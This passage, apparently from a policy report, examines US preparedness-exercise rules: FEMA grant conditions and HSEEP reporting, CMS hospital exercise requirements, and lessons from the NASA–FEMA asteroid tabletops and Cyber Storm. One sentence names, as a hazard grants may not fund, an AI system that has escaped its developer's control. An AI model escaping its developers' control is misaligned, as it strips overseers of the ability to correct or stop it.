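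FEMA asks for reports on tabletop exercises that validate critical plans, and on large functional and full-scale exercises at the state, tribal or regional level. It discourages reports on local drills. This seems right, since federal officials don't need reports on drills as small as Central City's three half-hour ones.

The deadline has a bigger gap because the 90 days can start at the end of a whole progressive series. If a grant had paid for Central City's two-year series and the state had reported it as a single series, FEMA might not have learned until month 27 about the problem from the month 6 tabletop. FEMA would also have had no way to know that the city had corrected its annex long before then.

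FEMA supervises the performance grant more closely. A state must put every exercise the grant pays for into a work plan that FEMA approves, and report on progress each quarter. The funding notice, FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Emergency Management Performance Grant (EMPG) Program*, has a separate appendix on the work plan. Staff paid from the grant must also take a set of courses that includes either an introduction to exercises or a course in exercise design.

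The terms for fiscal 2025 were probably much the same. DHS's *Notice of Funding Opportunity (NOFO) Fiscal Year 2025 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2025) refers recipients to FEMA's *Preparedness Grants Manual* (2025) for the details. The manual already had a section on exercises, and FEMA did not list exercises among the sections it revised for 2026.

The Department of Health and Human Services funds preparedness separately, through the Hospital Preparedness Program and the Public Health Emergency Preparedness agreements with health departments. Both have their own exercise requirements, and FEMA's deadlines do not apply to them. A health department that joins a FEMA-funded exercise may therefore have to write up the same event twice, using a different list of capabilities each time.

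### Which hazards the money can cover

The terrorism condition limits what a state can exercise with the larger grant. FEMA allows projects that also help with other hazards, so a state could pay for Central City's alert exercises if they improved the response to a chemical attack. The state could not easily pay for an exercise on a flood, or on an AI system that had escaped its developer's control without terrorist involvement.

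DHS also sets national priorities, and for 2026 it lists crowded places, homeland security task forces and intelligence-sharing centers, cybersecurity, election security and border enforcement. Cybersecurity is the closest match for a planner who wants to run an exercise on an AI hazard. States must also spend at least 35% of their main homeland security funds on preventing terrorism through law enforcement. In 2025, DHS counted regional full-scale exercises on terrorism toward that share, which gave states another reason to choose them.

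The performance grant is a better source of money for exercises on an unfamiliar hazard. Each state negotiates its priorities with the head of its FEMA region, and the exercise terms do not limit those priorities to hazards with an existing plan. The state would still need to show that the exercise served a high-priority capability, such as public warning or operational coordination.

### What happens to a state that does not comply

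If a recipient breaks any term of a grant, FEMA can add special conditions, withhold money until the recipient corrects the problem, or use stronger remedies under federal grant rules. In the 2025 notice, DHS also reserved the right to end a grant for noncompliance. These powers cover exercise requirements, but the manual's sections on exercises include no separate penalty.

Under the 2025 notice, late financial reports, performance reports or audits may delay a recipient's money. After-action reports are not on the notice's list.

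DHS can withhold money to enforce some other grant conditions, but it has no comparable hold for the exercise terms. In 2026, it will withhold 20% of each recipient's homeland security award until the recipient proves it has met the election security requirements. In 2025, it could hold up to 30% of an award if the proposed projects did not fit the national priorities.

A hold of that size would be a poor response to a late exercise report, because it could delay training or equipment that the exercise had shown the state needed. But the contrast suggests that states face little risk from a missing report and more from problems with their election security paperwork.

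### How the terms have changed

The current grant terms set looser requirements for planning workshops, exercise subjects and reports than the 2003 rules did, in keeping with FEMA's move from compliance to flexibility in 2012.

More recently, one deadline has been extended. An earlier edition of the grants manual, in the public records of the City of Santa Ana, California, required recipients to submit their multi-year schedule before January 31. Its wording closely matches the homeland security terms, which now set the deadline at April 30. The extra three months are probably more useful to tribes and large urban areas than to states, which may not benefit much because the performance grant still requires the same schedule by January.

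FEMA has become more specific about the schedule. Under the 2026 terms, it should cover at least three years and recipients should update it annually, while the corresponding passage in the earlier edition called only for a current multi-year plan. Over two decades, federal conditions have moved away from individual exercises and toward planning a whole program.

### What the paperwork notices show

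FEMA has to estimate how much work its forms create before the White House budget office approves them. It published estimates for the three HSEEP forms, which share the control number 1660-0118, in the Federal Register in February 2023 and June 2026.

| Annual estimate | February 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State, local and tribal governments responding | 253 | 253 |
| Responses | 471 | 471 |
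| Hours of work | 14,458 | 14,458 |
| Cost to those governments | $794,901 | $1,281,412 |
| Cost to the federal government | $73,630 | $80,054 |

The first three rows did not change in more than three years. FEMA probably carried the old figures forward, so the notices cannot show whether governments are filing more or fewer reports. The cost to respondents rose by 61%, from about $55 to $89 for each hour of work, and FEMA gave no reason in the notices. FEMA received no public comments on the December 2022 notice that preceded the 2023 one.

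The estimates suggest that FEMA sees only a small part of the country's exercises. If each of the 253 governments files its schedule once a year, 218 responses remain for after-action reports and requests for help from the National Exercise Program, fewer than one per government. Oregon alone scheduled almost 200 exercises for 2026.

FEMA also appears to spend little time on each response it receives. The federal cost is about $170 per response, compared with about $2,700 for the government that writes it. At $89 an hour, $170 pays for about two hours of work, which is enough to read and file a report but not to check whether a state has carried out its corrective actions. Some FEMA staff who supervise grants may do such checks under another budget, which the estimate would leave out.

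### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, states went to court over several new grant conditions. None of the main disputes was about exercises, but they affected the money for exercises and the time that states had to spend it. NEMA (2026), the association of state emergency management directors, summarizes the cases:

- Illinois and other states sued in May 2025 over conditions that tied grants to immigration enforcement. A federal court in Rhode Island struck the conditions down.
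- The same state led a second suit in September, over the department's reallocation of money from both grants. The court ruled for the states on December 22.
- Michigan sued in November over two other terms. One gave states a single year to use their grants. The other required them to certify their population, in a way that involved residents' immigration status. A federal court in Oregon struck down both terms on December 23.

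The one-year limit is the part of *Michigan v. FEMA* that matters most for exercises. In its 2025 notice, DHS had projected a three-year period for the homeland security grant, and a progressive series often needs that long. With one year of funding, Central City could have held its seminar, workshop, tabletop, game and drills, but not its functional exercise in month 17 or its full-scale exercise in month 24. The limit would have given a state a reason to fund several short exercises instead of one series, or to hold the large exercise before fixing the problems found in the small ones.

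The population requirement applied to the performance grant, and FEMA called it a "funding hold". That grant pays for emergency managers as well as exercises, so a long hold could have left a state without the staff to run an exercise it had scheduled.

FEMA appealed but then gave up. On May 11, 2026, a senior FEMA official told recipients in *Grant Programs Directorate Information Bulletin No. 562* (Hoffman, 2026) that they would have three years to use their 2025 grants and would not have to certify their population. The other terms applied throughout the dispute, so states still owed FEMA their schedules and exercise reports while they were unsure how long they had to spend the money.

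The 2026 homeland security grant also runs for three years, to August 2029. Other causes of delay may remain. A Senate staff director told NEMA members in March that a departmental rule requiring special approval for spending of $100,000 or more had delayed grants and contracts. It is unclear how many exercises states postponed or canceled because of the rule or the lawsuits.

### Whether the conditions reward the right thing

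The grant conditions have probably done much to spread HSEEP. States and cities as different as Alaska and Los Angeles now publish multi-year schedules with the same name and similar contents. Some might have done this anyway, because a shared calendar is useful. But a voluntary manual alone would probably not lead nearly every state to send a schedule to the same FEMA address each year.

It is much less clear that the conditions lead states to fix the problems their exercises reveal. The exercise terms require a state to tell FEMA about an exercise within 90 days, and its report should list corrective actions with deadlines. The terms do not require the state to report later on whether it carried out those actions. Central City's state could file a complete report on the schools that received the wrong advice, leave the annex unchanged, and still meet every deadline in the exercise terms.

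States have responded to these terms much as one would expect. GAO's 2009 audit, for example, found improvement plans missing, though conditions were different then. The basic incentive remains, because running a new exercise produces a document that FEMA asks for and repairing an annex does not.

Grant money may add to this. A grant can pay for the overtime, contractors and props of a full-scale exercise, and the homeland security grant requires no contribution from the state. Many fixes, such as rewriting an annex or settling a dispute between two departments, need little money but a lot of attention from senior staff, which a grant does little to provide.

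There is a reasonable case for the present arrangement, because other parts of the grants push states toward repairs. FEMA requires states to review their capabilities every year and direct money toward the gaps. For the performance grant, it names after-action reports as one source for identifying those gaps. A state can use either grant to rewrite a plan or train staff, and must report progress on any such project funded by the performance grant. FEMA may well notice a repair that costs money, then, even though the exercise terms do not cover it.

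It is also far easier for FEMA to verify that a state held an exercise than that it fixed a weakness. If FEMA rewarded states for closing corrective actions, some would write easier actions or close them early. A state that found 20 serious weaknesses could look worse than one that found only two because its exercise was too easy. Paying for exercises at least avoids punishing states for reporting their weaknesses honestly.

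FEMA could improve the incentive without creating that problem by requiring each recipient to use one exercise a year to retest a corrective action it had marked as complete. The recipient would report the result whether or not the fix had worked. For Central City, this might mean a one-hour functional exercise to see whether all three schools receive the text of the alert. The state would still be producing a document for FEMA, but it would include evidence of whether a fix had worked.

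The effect of the current conditions would be hard to measure because all 56 eligible governments receive the homeland security grant, so there is no similar group without it. FEMA could test a new condition more easily by introducing it in half of its ten regions a year before the others. Evaluators could then compare how many of the weaknesses found in one year's exercises remained the next year in each group of regions.

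## Exercises required of hospitals since 2016

FEMA's grant conditions mostly bind governments, but many hospitals are private. The federal agency with the most power over them is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which pays for much of their patients' care. CMS runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, and oversees Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. To receive money from either program, a hospital must meet "conditions of participation". In September 2016, CMS published a rule that made emergency preparedness, including regular exercises, one of these conditions.

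According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation Date Nears for HHS Emergency Preparedness (EP) Rule*, CMS concluded in 2013 that the existing patchwork of laws, guidelines and accreditation standards "falls far short" of what was needed. CMS's *Notification of Final Rule Published* (2016) set November 16, 2017, as the deadline for providers to comply. The rule now covers 19 types of provider, including nursing homes, hospices and dialysis centers. CMS modeled the requirements for the other types on those for hospitals.

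### The four elements

The hospital requirements are in section 482.15 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, has the text as of February 2026. Each hospital must have:

- an emergency plan that rests on a written assessment of the risks to the hospital and its community
- policies and procedures for carrying out the plan, on subjects such as evacuation, backup power, food and water, and keeping track of patients
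- a communication plan, with contact details for staff, other hospitals and emergency officials, and a second way of reaching officials and staff
- a training and testing program that follows from the other three

The hospital must review all four at least every two years. Their order is much like FEMA's preparedness cycle, so a hospital should have a procedure to test by the time it holds an exercise.

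CMS lets a hospital use the same procedure for more than one hazard. *State Operations Manual Appendix Z* (2021), the guidance for inspectors, notes that a hospital might evacuate in the same way for a flood and a fire. The hospital must write down when it would evacuate and who would start the response. Sharing a procedure saves paperwork, and a procedure organized around evacuation may also work for a hazard its writers did not foresee.

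### Two exercises a year

A hospital must test its emergency plan at least twice a year:

1. One test must be a full-scale exercise that involves the community. If no such exercise is accessible, the hospital can run its own functional exercise.
2. The other can be a second exercise of either kind, a mock disaster drill, a tabletop exercise or a workshop. A tabletop or workshop needs a facilitator, a clinically relevant scenario, and prepared questions or messages that challenge the plan.

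The second list is not exhaustive, so a hospital could presumably propose a game. CMS's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers*, a filing on the rule's paperwork burden, summarizes the duty as any two of the listed types, but under the regulation two tabletops in a year would not be enough.

If a real emergency forces a hospital to activate its emergency plan, the hospital can skip its next required exercise of the first kind, but it must still conduct the second kind.

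The hospital must also analyze how it performed in every exercise and real emergency, keep records, and revise its plan "as needed". Inspectors, whom CMS calls surveyors, ask for:

- an explanation from hospital leaders of how managers and staff took part
- documents from each exercise, such as the exercise plan and the after-action report
- evidence that the hospital looked for a community exercise if it did not join one, including whom it contacted, when, and why it could not take part
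- the hospital's analysis, and the changes it made to its emergency program as a result

At a minimum, the after-action report should cover what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what went well, what the hospital could do better, and a timetable for improvements. CMS tells facilities to keep proof of compliance available for at least three years. Later in the same document, it recommends that hospitals keep two years of exercise records, so three years is the safer choice.

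These terms go further than FEMA's grant conditions because a surveyor can ask what the hospital changed after an exercise. The hospital does not have to show that the change worked, though CMS suggests holding a tabletop exercise first, correcting the procedures, and then testing the corrections in the larger exercise.

Exercises should not repeat the same scenario every year, and the scenario has to come from the hospital's own risk assessment. If Central City held a full-scale exercise on a hazard missing from that assessment, the hospital could not properly count it. This is a fairly small obstacle to exercises on new hazards, since the hospital writes the assessment and can add to it at any time.

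### A looser meaning of "full-scale"

CMS explicitly releases hospitals from HSEEP's definition of a full-scale exercise. The table compares how the two use this and two related terms.

| Term | HSEEP | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale exercise | Several organizations respond with real crews and equipment | Any drill, functional exercise or full-scale exercise that simulates an emergency affecting the facility and its community |
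| Functional exercise | Managers respond in real time while exercise staff simulate the field | Much the same, with a reference to HSEEP |
| Workshop | Participants write a plan, procedure or agreement | Participants discuss a scenario that challenges a plan they already have |

CMS notes that large exercises with many agencies may take place only every three to five years, so many hospitals could not have met a strict annual rule. The looser definition lets a hospital organize a smaller exercise with its neighbors instead. In CMS's example, a hospital, a nursing home, a dialysis center and a home health agency test what would happen to one another's patients if dialysis and home care stopped for a long time.

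However, a hospital that records a "full-scale exercise" may have run only a two-hour drill. Confusingly, CMS also describes full-scale exercises in the same guidance as "boots on the ground" events in which staff treat mock patients. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Guidance for Emergency Preparedness Regulations*, written for nursing homes, lists the revised definition among the changes in an extensive update. The 2021 guidance also links to the 2013 edition of HSEEP, which FEMA replaced in 2020.

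In its guidance, CMS defines a "workshop" as a planning meeting, seminar or practice session that sets the strategy for an exercise program. CMS says this definition follows HSEEP, but HSEEP treats seminars and workshops as different types of exercise. The regulation also requires a workshop to have a scenario and a facilitator, which makes it hard to distinguish from a tabletop exercise.

### One hospital's two-year calendar

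Suppose Central City has a private hospital with 200 beds. Its calendar might look like this:

| Date | Event | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | Tabletop exercise on a cyberattack that locks staff out of patient records | Year 1's exercise of choice |
| October, year 1 | Staff treat 20 mock patients in the city's full-scale exercise on a chemical spill | Year 1's full-scale exercise |
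| February, year 2 | An ice storm cuts the power for two days, and the hospital activates its emergency plan and moves 30 patients | A real activation |
| June, year 2 | Drill in which two wards switch to paper medication charts, a weakness from the tabletop | Year 2's exercise of choice |
| October, year 2 | No exercise | Exempt because of the ice storm |

To claim the exemption, the hospital has to document that it activated the plan. Staff alerts, closure records, meeting minutes or a federal waiver issued for the emergency would be enough. The hospital must also complete an after-action review of the storm and act on the results. A short power cut that the generator handled would not count if no one activated the plan.

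The exemption depends on the order of events. If the storm had come in November of year 2, after an October exercise, the hospital would have been exempt in October of year 3 instead. In a similar example from CMS, a hospital completes its full-scale exercise in January 2020 and activates its plan in March. It can skip the full-scale exercise due in January 2021, but not the exercise of choice it had scheduled for November 2020.

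Exempting the hospital makes sense, because moving 30 patients in an ice storm is a harder test than most exercises, and the staff need time to fix what went wrong. But the staff did not practice decontamination during the storm, and they might not practice it with the fire department again until two years after the chemical spill exercise. A hospital that activates its plan for a storm every winter might rarely have to hold a full-scale exercise.

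### The 2019 changes and the proposals of 2026

CMS eased the rule in September 2019. Outpatient providers such as clinics gained the most, because they now have to run one exercise a year instead of two. Hospitals still have to run two, as CMS (2026) confirmed in a summary of its latest paperwork filing, but they have more options for the second. They also have to review their plans and train their staff every two years instead of every year. They no longer have to document their efforts to contact emergency officials about working together, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) still required them to do.

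The White House budget office's approval of the rule's paperwork expired in January 2023, and in June 2025 CMS asked for public comments on renewing it. It received five submissions. Provider groups objected to the burden and to overlap with state and local requirements, while individuals wrote in support. CMS replied that the 2016 requirements, as modified in 2019, were still in effect. A provider can satisfy them by meeting a state or local requirement that is at least as strict, and CMS would need a new rule to change them.

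In a letter dated March 9, APIC (2026), an association of 15,000 infection prevention specialists, urged CMS to enforce the requirements fully and called the burden "necessary and appropriate". The letter asks for the "reinstatement" of the requirements, although only the paperwork approval had lapsed.

LeadingAge's *Deregulation Proposed Rule Under Review at OMB* (2026) reported in July that a CMS proposal to modernize the conditions of participation and reduce their burden had reached the White House for review. In November CMS proposed what is probably the same rule, which would change requirements for 21 types of provider and supplier, according to Cedar News' *CMS Proposes Rolling Back Hospital and Nursing Home Requirements* (2026).

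CMS's November proposal would repeal the requirements for staff training on patient transfers and on readiness for emergency services, as Gayed (2026) describes in *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year*. Both requirements took effect in July 2025. They are separate from the exercise requirement because CMS lists them under discharge planning and emergency services, not under the emergency preparedness condition. It is unclear whether the final rule will change the exercises. The proposal has no force until CMS finalizes it, so as of December 2026 hospitals must still conduct two exercises a year.

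### What the exercises cost

CMS estimates that the emergency preparedness requirements cost providers $401 million and 1.25 million hours a year. Exercises account for about 12% of the dollar cost, or $47.7 million, and reviewing emergency plans accounts for more than half. The total excludes nursing homes because a 1987 law exempts their rules from this kind of estimate.

CMS estimates that exercises take a hospital nine hours and cost $2,889 a year. It multiplied the nine hours by $321, the combined hourly cost of an administrator, a nurse and a facilities director. If all three work for nine hours, the exercises take 27 staff hours. If the nine hours are the total for all three, the cost should be about a third as high.

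Either way, the estimate covers writing scenarios, analyzing results and keeping records. It evidently leaves out the time of the staff who take part, which is partly why the exercise requirement looks cheap. If 100 staff spent four hours in a full-scale exercise, their time would cost $36,400 at the $91 an hour that CMS uses for nurses. By contrast, according to Gayed, the 2025 training rules that CMS wants to repeal take 3.26 million hours of hospital staff time a year, a figure that presumably includes the time of the people being trained.

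CMS also left 3,296 of the 4,417 hospitals in its data out of its cost estimate. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, already required those hospitals to hold exercises, so CMS treated the work as something they would do anyway. The estimate totals $3.2 million for the other 1,121 hospitals.

### Compliance and effect

State surveyors, who inspect hospitals on behalf of CMS, read the exercise records on site, and CMS does not collect them. For existing facilities, CMS budgets one hour of a surveyor's time, at $64, to check the exercises. This is even less than the roughly two hours FEMA estimates for each HSEEP form, but unlike a grant monitor at a desk, a surveyor can check a report's claims in person. If the after-action report says that nurses now know the new evacuation route, the surveyor can ask a nurse on the ward.

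Surveyors' findings are still mainly about compliance. A hospital cited for a missing after-action report has broken the rule and may have learned little from the exercise. Passing an inspection shows that a hospital held two exercises and wrote them up, but this is weak evidence that it could move 200 patients at night. Because each hospital keeps its own records, CMS cannot easily see whether hundreds of hospitals are finding the same weakness.

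Any improvement in how hospitals coped with hurricanes after November 2017 might owe little to the rule, since three-quarters of them had already been holding exercises. A more informative test of the rule's effect on patients would compare the change in outcomes at the 1,121 hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation with the change at accredited ones, in storms of similar strength. The two groups may differ in size and location, so researchers would need several years of data from before the rule to check that outcomes in both had been following similar trends.

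In 2019, CMS halved the number of exercises required of clinics but not of hospitals, which allows a second comparison. But COVID-19 arrived a few months later and affected clinics and hospitals so differently that its effects would be hard to separate from those of the rule.

### Why CMS could make private hospitals exercise

A hospital can legally refuse to hold exercises only if it gives up Medicare and Medicaid patients, which few general hospitals could afford to do. FEMA has much less leverage over states, because a state that breaks its grant terms risks only its preparedness money. CMS did not need a new law to require the exercises, because the Social Security Act already allowed the health secretary to set requirements for patients' health and safety.

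The severity of the penalty can also make the threat less believable. Cutting off a town's only hospital over a late after-action report would hurt the patients the rule is meant to protect, so the threat is more believable for a hospital with no emergency program than for one with poor paperwork.

CMS also added emergency preparedness to the conditions that state surveyors were already checking in hospitals. It estimates that these reviews cost the federal government $14.2 million a year for all the provider types in its filing. A regulator that had to recruit and train inspectors for a previously uninspected industry would pay far more and take longer to begin.

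Hospitals also knew how to do much of what CMS asked. Accredited hospitals and dialysis centers already had to run regular tests under other rules. CMS could take definitions from HSEEP and point hospitals to exercises that local agencies and regional healthcare coalitions were already holding. If there was no community exercise to join, CMS accepted one held inside the hospital, so a rural hospital could comply without waiting for its county.

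This existing knowledge would be the hardest condition to reproduce in another industry. A government with enough leverage could order AI developers, for example, to hold two exercises a year, and could send inspectors to read the reports. But the first item in a hospital's after-action report is what was supposed to happen, which the hospital can copy from its evacuation policy. A company with no policy for the hazard being exercised would have to leave that item blank or make up an answer.

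## Exercising for a hazard that has no established response

For some hazards, nobody has yet written down what is supposed to happen. The argument against using HSEEP for such a hazard has five steps:

1. To evaluate an exercise, someone has to compare what people did with a standard.
2. HSEEP users take their standards from existing plans, procedures and targets.
3. A hazard without an established response has no plans, procedures or targets.
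4. Nobody can therefore evaluate an exercise on that hazard.
5. People may still leave the exercise feeling prepared, which could be worse than not holding it.

The argument works well against drills, because FEMA wants clearly defined procedures in place before a drill begins. It is weaker against the rest of HSEEP doctrine, and the asteroid exercises that NASA and FEMA began in 2013 help show why.

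### Judging an exercise without an existing plan

FEMA counts developing plans as one purpose of exercises, so comparing people's actions with an existing plan is only one way to learn from an exercise. If Central City held a workshop to write a missing procedure, an evaluator could test the draft by giving it to a duty officer who had not attended and seeing whether the officer could follow it. This test would not require an older procedure for comparison.

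A game does not need a benchmark either, because players can compare strategies with one another. But if the umpire guesses what happens after each move, the results mostly reflect the umpire's beliefs.

An exercise on a hazard with no established response is much more useful when the hazard itself is well understood, as asteroids are. When NASA and FEMA held their second asteroid exercise in May 2014, nobody had ever deflected an asteroid, but physicists could calculate what a deflection would take. In the scenario, described in NASA's *Summary Report on TTX#2* (2014), space agencies had to change the asteroid's speed by 1.5 centimeters per second about two and a half years before impact. They launched six spacecraft, each heavy enough to provide half of that change, and three hit the asteroid.

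A target need not come from an existing plan. The same figure has the three parts of a capability target (a task, an amount and a deadline), but the planners calculated it from the asteroid's orbit, not from what any agency could already do. Since the 2020 edition of HSEEP lets users define their own capabilities, a planning team could put a target like this on an evaluation guide, even if the team expected everyone to miss it.

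This freedom is easy to misuse. If nobody knows how a hazard behaves, a planner can still set a target of "contain it within one hour", but the hour is a guess. Formally rating performance against that target would make the guess look better founded than it is.

### Tasks that most disasters share

Emergency services can do some familiar work in almost any hazard. Participants in the 2014 exercise thought they could borrow from response plans for improvised nuclear devices and from hurricane evacuation studies. After a later exercise in North Carolina, NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022) concluded that the general US frameworks for disaster response were flexible enough for an asteroid impact. Evaluators could judge the state's warnings, evacuation and shelters much as they would for a hurricane.

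But borrowed plans can include wrong assumptions. Participants used to hurricanes did not understand why an accurate damage forecast would not be available until six days before impact. In the scenario, astronomers could not measure the asteroid's size precisely until it came within radar range. Leviticus Lewis, a FEMA official who helped organize the exercises, told CBS News that the hazard is so different from others that emergency managers first need to learn about it.

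Good performance on shared tasks can also hide a failure on the task that matters most. A city might send its alert on time and evacuate every school even though no agency can stop an approaching asteroid. Evaluators should rate the shared tasks separately from the task of stopping the hazard.

### When the finding is that nothing exists

Participants can report that a procedure or a piece of equipment is missing, and they can do so in useful detail. In the first asteroid exercise, in April 2013, astronomers discovered an object up to 100 meters across about a month before it might hit the eastern United States. NASA's *Tabletop Exercise for Short Warning Near Earth Object Impact Event* (2013) describes the search for a way to stop it:

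- The team found three suitable rockets already on launch pads, in Russia, China and the United States.
- It ruled out the two foreign rockets because the payload would not fit their connections.
- It found no US spacecraft with the right components for an interception.
- It concluded that nobody could build and launch one in time, even at the highest national priority.

A main purpose of the 2013 exercise was to acquaint FEMA with the hazard, and its officials probably learned more from watching each option fail than they would have from a memo. This was a reason to hold the exercise even though an engineer could have quickly told FEMA the result. It was also a reason to depart from FEMA's own advice, which is to address known shortfalls, such as the shortage of ready spacecraft, before exercising a capability. The reason gets weaker each time the same people hear the same finding.

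### Plans that reassure

Work in sociology supports the last step of the argument, about false confidence. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke calls plans that reassure people without being workable "fantasy documents." He argues that organizations produce them when they have to appear in control of a danger they have little experience with. His cases include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, for evacuating Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war.

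Clarke describes how planners can make an unfamiliar disaster seem manageable by likening it to a familiar one, as civil defense officials did when they treated nuclear war as a larger version of a natural disaster. In some of the North Carolina discussion, participants similarly expected emergency managers to use their everyday methods on a much larger scale. This may be reasonable for the 70-meter asteroid in that scenario, which exploded in the air with the energy of about ten megatons of TNT, but it would be less reasonable for one that devastated several states and destroyed the agencies that were supposed to send help.

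A tabletop exercise can make a fantasy document more convincing, because nobody has to carry out the impossible step. The 2013 exercise had nearly the opposite effect, because the organizers let the response fail and NASA reported the failure. Whether an exercise supports a fantasy or exposes it depends largely on whether the scenario allows the plan to fail.

Clarke's cases suggest asking which steps of a plan nobody has ever performed at the required scale, and whether this is stated in the plan. He chose plans that illustrate how planning for unfamiliar disasters goes wrong, so they do not show how often it does.

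There is little direct evidence on whether these exercises make people overconfident. After the fifth asteroid exercise, in 2024, 91% of participants who returned a feedback form agreed that they felt better prepared, according to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024). The same report lists 13 gaps and notes that there is no disaster management plan specific to an asteroid impact. The participants may have been right, because someone who learns whom to call is a little better prepared, but NASA did not measure what they could do.

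The public reaction was not all reassurance either. NASA complained of misleading headlines afterward about how unprepared the participants had been.

### Five asteroid exercises, 2013 to 2024

The asteroid series is long enough that the gaps participants found can be compared with what agencies later built. The table draws on the four NASA reports above and, for the third exercise, on a summary by NASA (2016).

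| Date | Participants | Warning time | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2013 | 35 people, mostly from federal agencies and laboratories | One month | A usable spacecraft, a national response plan and a working group |
| May 20, 2014 | 50 people, mostly from federal agencies | Seven years | Deflection methods as advanced as detection, a working group and a communications plan |
| October 25, 2016 | Federal, California and local responders | Four years | Time for a deflection mission |
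| February 23–24, 2022 | More than 200 people, including North Carolina responders | Six months | 11 gaps, including early detection and fast reconnaissance |
| April 2–3, 2024 | About 95 people, including foreign space agencies | 14 years | 13 gaps, including a process for choosing a space mission |

The planners of the 2016 exercise deliberately left too little time to deflect the asteroid so that emergency managers would have to plan a mass evacuation of Los Angeles, according to NASA JPL's *NASA, FEMA Hold Asteroid Emergency Planning Exercise*.

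NASA and FEMA planned the last two exercises with a modified version of HSEEP. In 2024, at least four note-takers covered each part of the discussion, using forms tied to the exercise's objectives. NASA then analyzed the notes and feedback forms for gaps and made a recommendation for each one. This only partly rebuts the claim that nobody can evaluate such an exercise, because some objectives were to "raise awareness" or "explore" a subject, which an exercise can hardly fail to do.

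Evaluation was also easier by 2022 because agencies had written part of the response since the earlier exercises. Participants could work from emergency protocols published in January 2021 and from NASA's policy on notifying other agencies about a threatening asteroid. They judged the notification policy good enough, with some improvements to the contact lists.

### What agencies built afterward

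| Missing item | When participants reported it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Working group across agencies | 2013 and 2014 | The White House's science and technology council convened one in January 2016 |
| National plan | 2013 | A strategy in June 2018, protocols in January 2021 and a new strategy in April 2023 |
| Means of deflection | 2013 and 2014 | A successful test in September 2022 |
| Fast reconnaissance of an asteroid | 2022 and 2024 | Three workshops and a report between the two exercises |
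| Disaster plan specific to an asteroid impact | 2024 | None at the time of the 2024 report |

On September 26, 2022, NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon of the asteroid Didymos. The crash changed Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes, according to The Planetary Society's *DART, NASA's test to stop an asteroid from hitting Earth*. Daniels (2022), in *Dinosaurs Did Not Have a Planetary Defense Program but NASA Does*, described it as humanity's first intentional, controlled deflection of an asteroid. Dimorphos is about 160 meters across, within the size range in the 2014 scenario.

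There is little sign that the exercises led to the DART test. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Near-Earth Object Preparedness Strategy and Action Plan* (2018) traces the main deflection techniques to a 2010 report by the National Research Council, published three years before the first exercise. DART already had a project manager and a system engineer when Reed, Cheng and colleagues presented *AIDA-DART Mission Overview* on October 14, 2016, 11 days before the third exercise. NASA would probably have flown the mission without the exercises, though they may have helped keep officials interested.

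The exercises are more likely to have led to the working group. Participants asked for one in 2013 and again in 2014, and it began work 20 months after the second request. Lewis, Paul Miller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Lindley Johnson of NASA had helped organize both exercises and became members of the group, with Johnson as a co-chair. The group then wrote the 2018 strategy, which called for regular exercises and for flight tests of deflection systems.

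Even here, the exercises were only one influence. In February 2013, seven weeks before the first exercise, an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The explosion may have done more than any tabletop exercise to persuade officials to act. The group also differed from the one participants first requested, which FEMA would have led.

Progress on the 11 gaps from 2022 was uneven. In NASA's *TTX5 Quicklook Report*, the organizers credit the 2022 after-action report with investments and actions on some of them. The fuller 2024 report gives the status of each:

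- Three had led to something concrete. NASA had confirmed a space telescope for finding asteroids, with a launch due in late 2027. Its damage modelers had trained additional staff, and the exercise team had improved its maps and charts.
- Five had led mainly to studies, workshops or discussions. One of these concerned the legal questions around using nuclear devices in space. The legal report that NASA cites is dated April 2020, almost two years before the exercise that found the gap.
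- One was that officials and the public knew little about the threat. NASA credited the improvement to DART, asteroids that passed close to Earth or hit it, and Hollywood movies.
- Two showed no clear progress. NASA had not refined its strategy against misinformation, and for scientists' limited knowledge of the national incident management system it described only what would be useful.

The telescope also meets a much older need, which NASA knew about without running an exercise. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 meters or larger by 2020, and by 2018 NASA and its partners had cataloged about a third. In 2024, Johnson still called incomplete knowledge of the asteroid population the "largest gap", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024).

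### Cyber Storm and the national incident plan

The federal Cyber Storm exercises are a less extreme case. When the series began, companies and agencies already knew how to handle many individual cyberattacks, but the country had little practice coordinating a response to several at once. A 2004 annex to the national response plan had assigned some of the coordinating duties, so the organizers started with a limited plan.

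The Department of Homeland Security held the first Cyber Storm exercise from February 6 to 10, 2006. More than 100 public and private organizations from five countries took part. The scenario combined attacks on energy, transportation and communications systems. In its report that September, the department found that participants generally handled single attacks well but had trouble recognizing that separate incidents were connected. It called for clearer roles and a common framework for sharing information.

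Cyber Storm II followed in March 2008, with nine states, 18 federal agencies and about 40 companies. The department reported that written procedures and existing relationships between organizations had helped people respond.

In May 2009 a White House review of cybersecurity policy called for a national incident response plan. The Department of Homeland Security had an interim version ready by September 2010 and tested it that month in Cyber Storm III, an exercise involving seven cabinet departments, 11 states, 12 other countries and about 60 companies. The department concluded that the plan was a sound framework but that the roles and procedures under it needed more work.

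The plan remained interim for six years. In July 2016 a presidential directive settled which federal agencies would lead each part of the response to a major cyberattack. The department published the final plan that December, more than ten years after the first exercise.

The exercises probably improved the plan, because organizers could test a draft and report what was unclear. But exercises could not settle disputes over which department was in charge; the president had to decide that. Real attacks also added pressure to resolve these problems, including the theft of millions of federal personnel records, which officials disclosed in 2015.

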